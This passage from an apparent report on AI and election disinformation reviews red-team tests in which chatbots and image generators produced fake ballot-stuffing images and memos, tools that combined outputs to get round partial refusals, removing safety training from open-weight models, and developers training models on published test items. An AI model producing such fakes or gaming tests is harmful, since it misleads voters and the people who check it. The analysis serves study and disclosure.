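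Combining several safeguards stops more false articles but also more honest work. If three filters each stop half of the requests for false articles and 10% of the legitimate requests, and their errors are independent, together they let through 12.5% of the requests for false articles and block 27% of the legitimate ones. In practice the errors are probably not independent. For example, a request in Igbo for an article making a false claim about an obscure local official is likely to get past a classifier, and the model may also lack the information to recognise the claim as false.

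### The Brennan Center's repeated tests

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested AI tools on American election falsehoods, and it repeated part of the test in October. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and similar subjects. Six chatbots disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning, which surprised Norden, who had expected them to end up agreeing with the user. An audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (de la Fuente et al.) had similar results. No model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedged answers to 22% of them.

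The chatbots were less reliable on details. A third of the answers contained a factual error, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI that found a similar error rate of nearly 36% in answers about elections. But Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, and concluded that 90% of the answers failed. The two studies may well have measured similar behaviour by different criteria.

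The Brennan Center's researchers then tried to create fake evidence for the same theories. All the major chatbots they asked helped them work out how to make it convincing. Most refused to write 100 ready-made prompts for image generators, but Grok wrote them. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that every tool they tested produced convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Some tools left out an incriminating detail instead of refusing, but a different company's tool could add it.

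When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves. NewsGuard had similar results with video. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that three chatbots failed to recognise videos without a visible watermark from OpenAI's generator Sora as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of tests.

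Ahmed concludes that companies have dealt with election disinformation in text but not in images. The tests don't quite support this, because the researchers mainly tested whether chatbots would accept a false claim, while they tested whether image tools would produce a fake on request. A chatbot that rejects a theory about stolen ballots may still write a false article about them, and several models in InfoOps Bench wrote most of the propaganda posts that researchers requested.

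In October the researchers tried their image requests again on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real improvement at only one company. Ahmed describes three changes:

| Tool | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes; its fast version was laxer than its slower one | Drew cartoons instead; the slower version refused to make the federal memo |
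| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | No visible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused in April to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

The evidence for ChatGPT's improvement is the strongest, because the change was consistent across the fraud requests. Gemini's images became more convincing to people, but Google still adds an invisible watermark that software can detect. Meta AI's change could partly be chance, because image generators involve randomness and an unchanged tool can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Showing that Meta AI had become less cautious would take many attempts on each date.

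The chatbots' failure to recognise fakes should be easier to fix, at least for images that still carry a label. California's AI Transparency Act has required labels in generated images since August. Norden said that of the chatbots his team tested after that date, only Gemini read the labels, and that it also became less confident in its verdicts. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in October that most chatbots still weren't checking for labels. Part of the difficulty is that the law doesn't require one company's labels to be readable by another company's tools.

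### How findings become fixes

The Brennan Center contacted the major AI companies on the day it published, and Norden said those that had replied were willing to talk. By October, OpenAI had closed the gap between the two versions of ChatGPT. Publication may have prompted this, though OpenAI also had its own reasons to tighten its rules before the midterms.

Red teams can report weaknesses privately to the developer instead of publishing them. NewsGuard sells this service, and O'Connor writes that it can reduce failures by two thirds or more. She doesn't explain how NewsGuard measured this, and the company is advertising its own product. Private reporting gives a developer time to fix a weakness before others learn of it. But the public can't tell whether the developer fixed it, and without publicity, the developer may not bother.

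Naming the models puts more pressure on the companies that make them. In 2024 NewsGuard used labels such as "Chatbot 1" in its monthly reports, but by August 2025 it was publishing the rate for each chatbot by name. Companies often respond to such results by disputing the test, as Google and OpenAI did when they objected that Full Fact had not used their ordinary consumer products. They can also train a model to handle the published examples without making it more careful in general.

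Retests are the best way to find out whether a fix worked. In 2024 Midjourney pledged to block images of the two main American presidential candidates, but CCDH's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024) found that Midjourney still made misleading images of them in half the tests. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* describes a March retest in which fact-checkers looked for the problems experts had found in January.

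Publication could also help imitators, depending on what the red team publishes. A list of debunked claims teaches a propagandist little, since anyone can think of asking for a false article. A ranking of models by compliance rate is more useful because it shows which one to use, but a propagandist could discover that in an afternoon. The wording that gets past a particular safeguard is more sensitive. Computer security researchers commonly tell the maker about a flaw first and publish once there is a fix. The Brennan Center did not wait for a fix. Norden described ChatGPT's laxer version publicly in August, and the October retest showed that OpenAI had closed the gap. Telling the maker first also works less well when many companies' models share a weakness, because no single company can fix it.

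Published tests also become less reliable over time. Anyone can download GlobalLies, so other researchers can repeat the experiment, but developers can also train models on it. A later model might refuse all 440 kinds of request and still write other hoaxes. InfoOps Bench avoids this problem by using new claims each week, but a change in a model's score may then come from the claims rather than the model. Researchers probably need both a fixed, private set of requests and a fresh set.

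They also need to test often, because companies update models without much notice. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024, partly to see how their answers changed after updates. A bad update shortly before a vote could affect many people. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 British election.

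Even frequent tests can miss a new falsehood if they use only old falsehoods. Norden expects most conspiracy theories about American elections to repeat familiar themes, which chatbots already dispute. False stories about individual candidates are less predictable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video, linked to Russia, that appeared in October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. The video accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate, of misconduct, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the accusation.

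### How developers rank the risk

Safety frameworks set out the risks that developers must test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* announced that OpenAI would handle persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

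This matters because OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches a "high" level in a tracked category until it has adequate safeguards. Under the new framework, no persuasion result can trigger this requirement. Persuasion is also absent from the framework's second list of risks, those that need more research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the one big change he was "definitely not okay with", and Fortune (2025) reported that other critics had also singled it out.

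OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It states that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria, but not which ones it fails. A successful vaccine hoax could plausibly kill thousands of people over several years, so persuasion may be severe enough. It seems more likely to fail the last two criteria, because people spread such hoaxes long before language models existed, and the harm is slow enough for others to respond.

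OpenAI's decision therefore follows fairly naturally from its criteria, and no known influence operation using its models has caused harm on that scale. The criteria themselves are more open to objection, because they are better suited to assessing a weapon than a gradual loss of trust. OpenAI partly acknowledges this when it argues that many problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions.

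Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own best-known framework. OpenAI still has a tier for harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about systemic risks that also covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. But its most urgent public warning in 2026 was about cyber capabilities. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model.

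In 2026, before releasing Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested for the first time whether models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were in place. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks without safeguards, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

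Published election policies vary widely. Bernard found in June 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had issued detailed plans for the midterms. Meta's statement did not mention safeguards for its chatbot or its Llama models, and xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear election policy. But a policy is poor evidence of how a model behaves. Mistral has rules about elections, but its small Ministral models complied with about nine in ten requests in InfoOps Bench.

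### What open-weight release changes

All four defences are much weaker once people can download a model and run it themselves.

| Defence | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stays in the model at first, but others can train it away |
| Classifier on the input | Works only if the person running the model installs it |
| Factual check by retrieval | Also optional, and the user can choose which sources it trusts |
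| Account monitoring | The developer has no accounts to monitor, though a company that hosts the model for others may |

Llama's terms of use prohibit creating disinformation, but Meta can't see what people do with a copy on their own computers. Khan and colleagues' proposed rule for news writing would have the same weakness. They tested their factual check on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, so anyone running the model privately could leave the check out.

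Removing a model's safeguards makes more difference when those safeguards were strong. In the NATO centre's test, a model with its safety training removed produced misinformation only about six percentage points more often than the intact DeepSeek-R1. The difference would be far greater for a model that refused nearly every request. Anthropic's tests without safeguards suggest that if someone released an open-weight model as capable as Opus 4.7, a propagandist who removed its refusals might be able to use it to complete more than half of the tasks in an influence operation.

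A developer that plans an open-weight release should therefore test what the model can do after others have altered it. For such releases, OpenAI's framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do, and it treats releasing the weights as a reason to assess the model again. But these rules cover only the tracked categories, so they don't require OpenAI to test how well an altered model would write propaganda.
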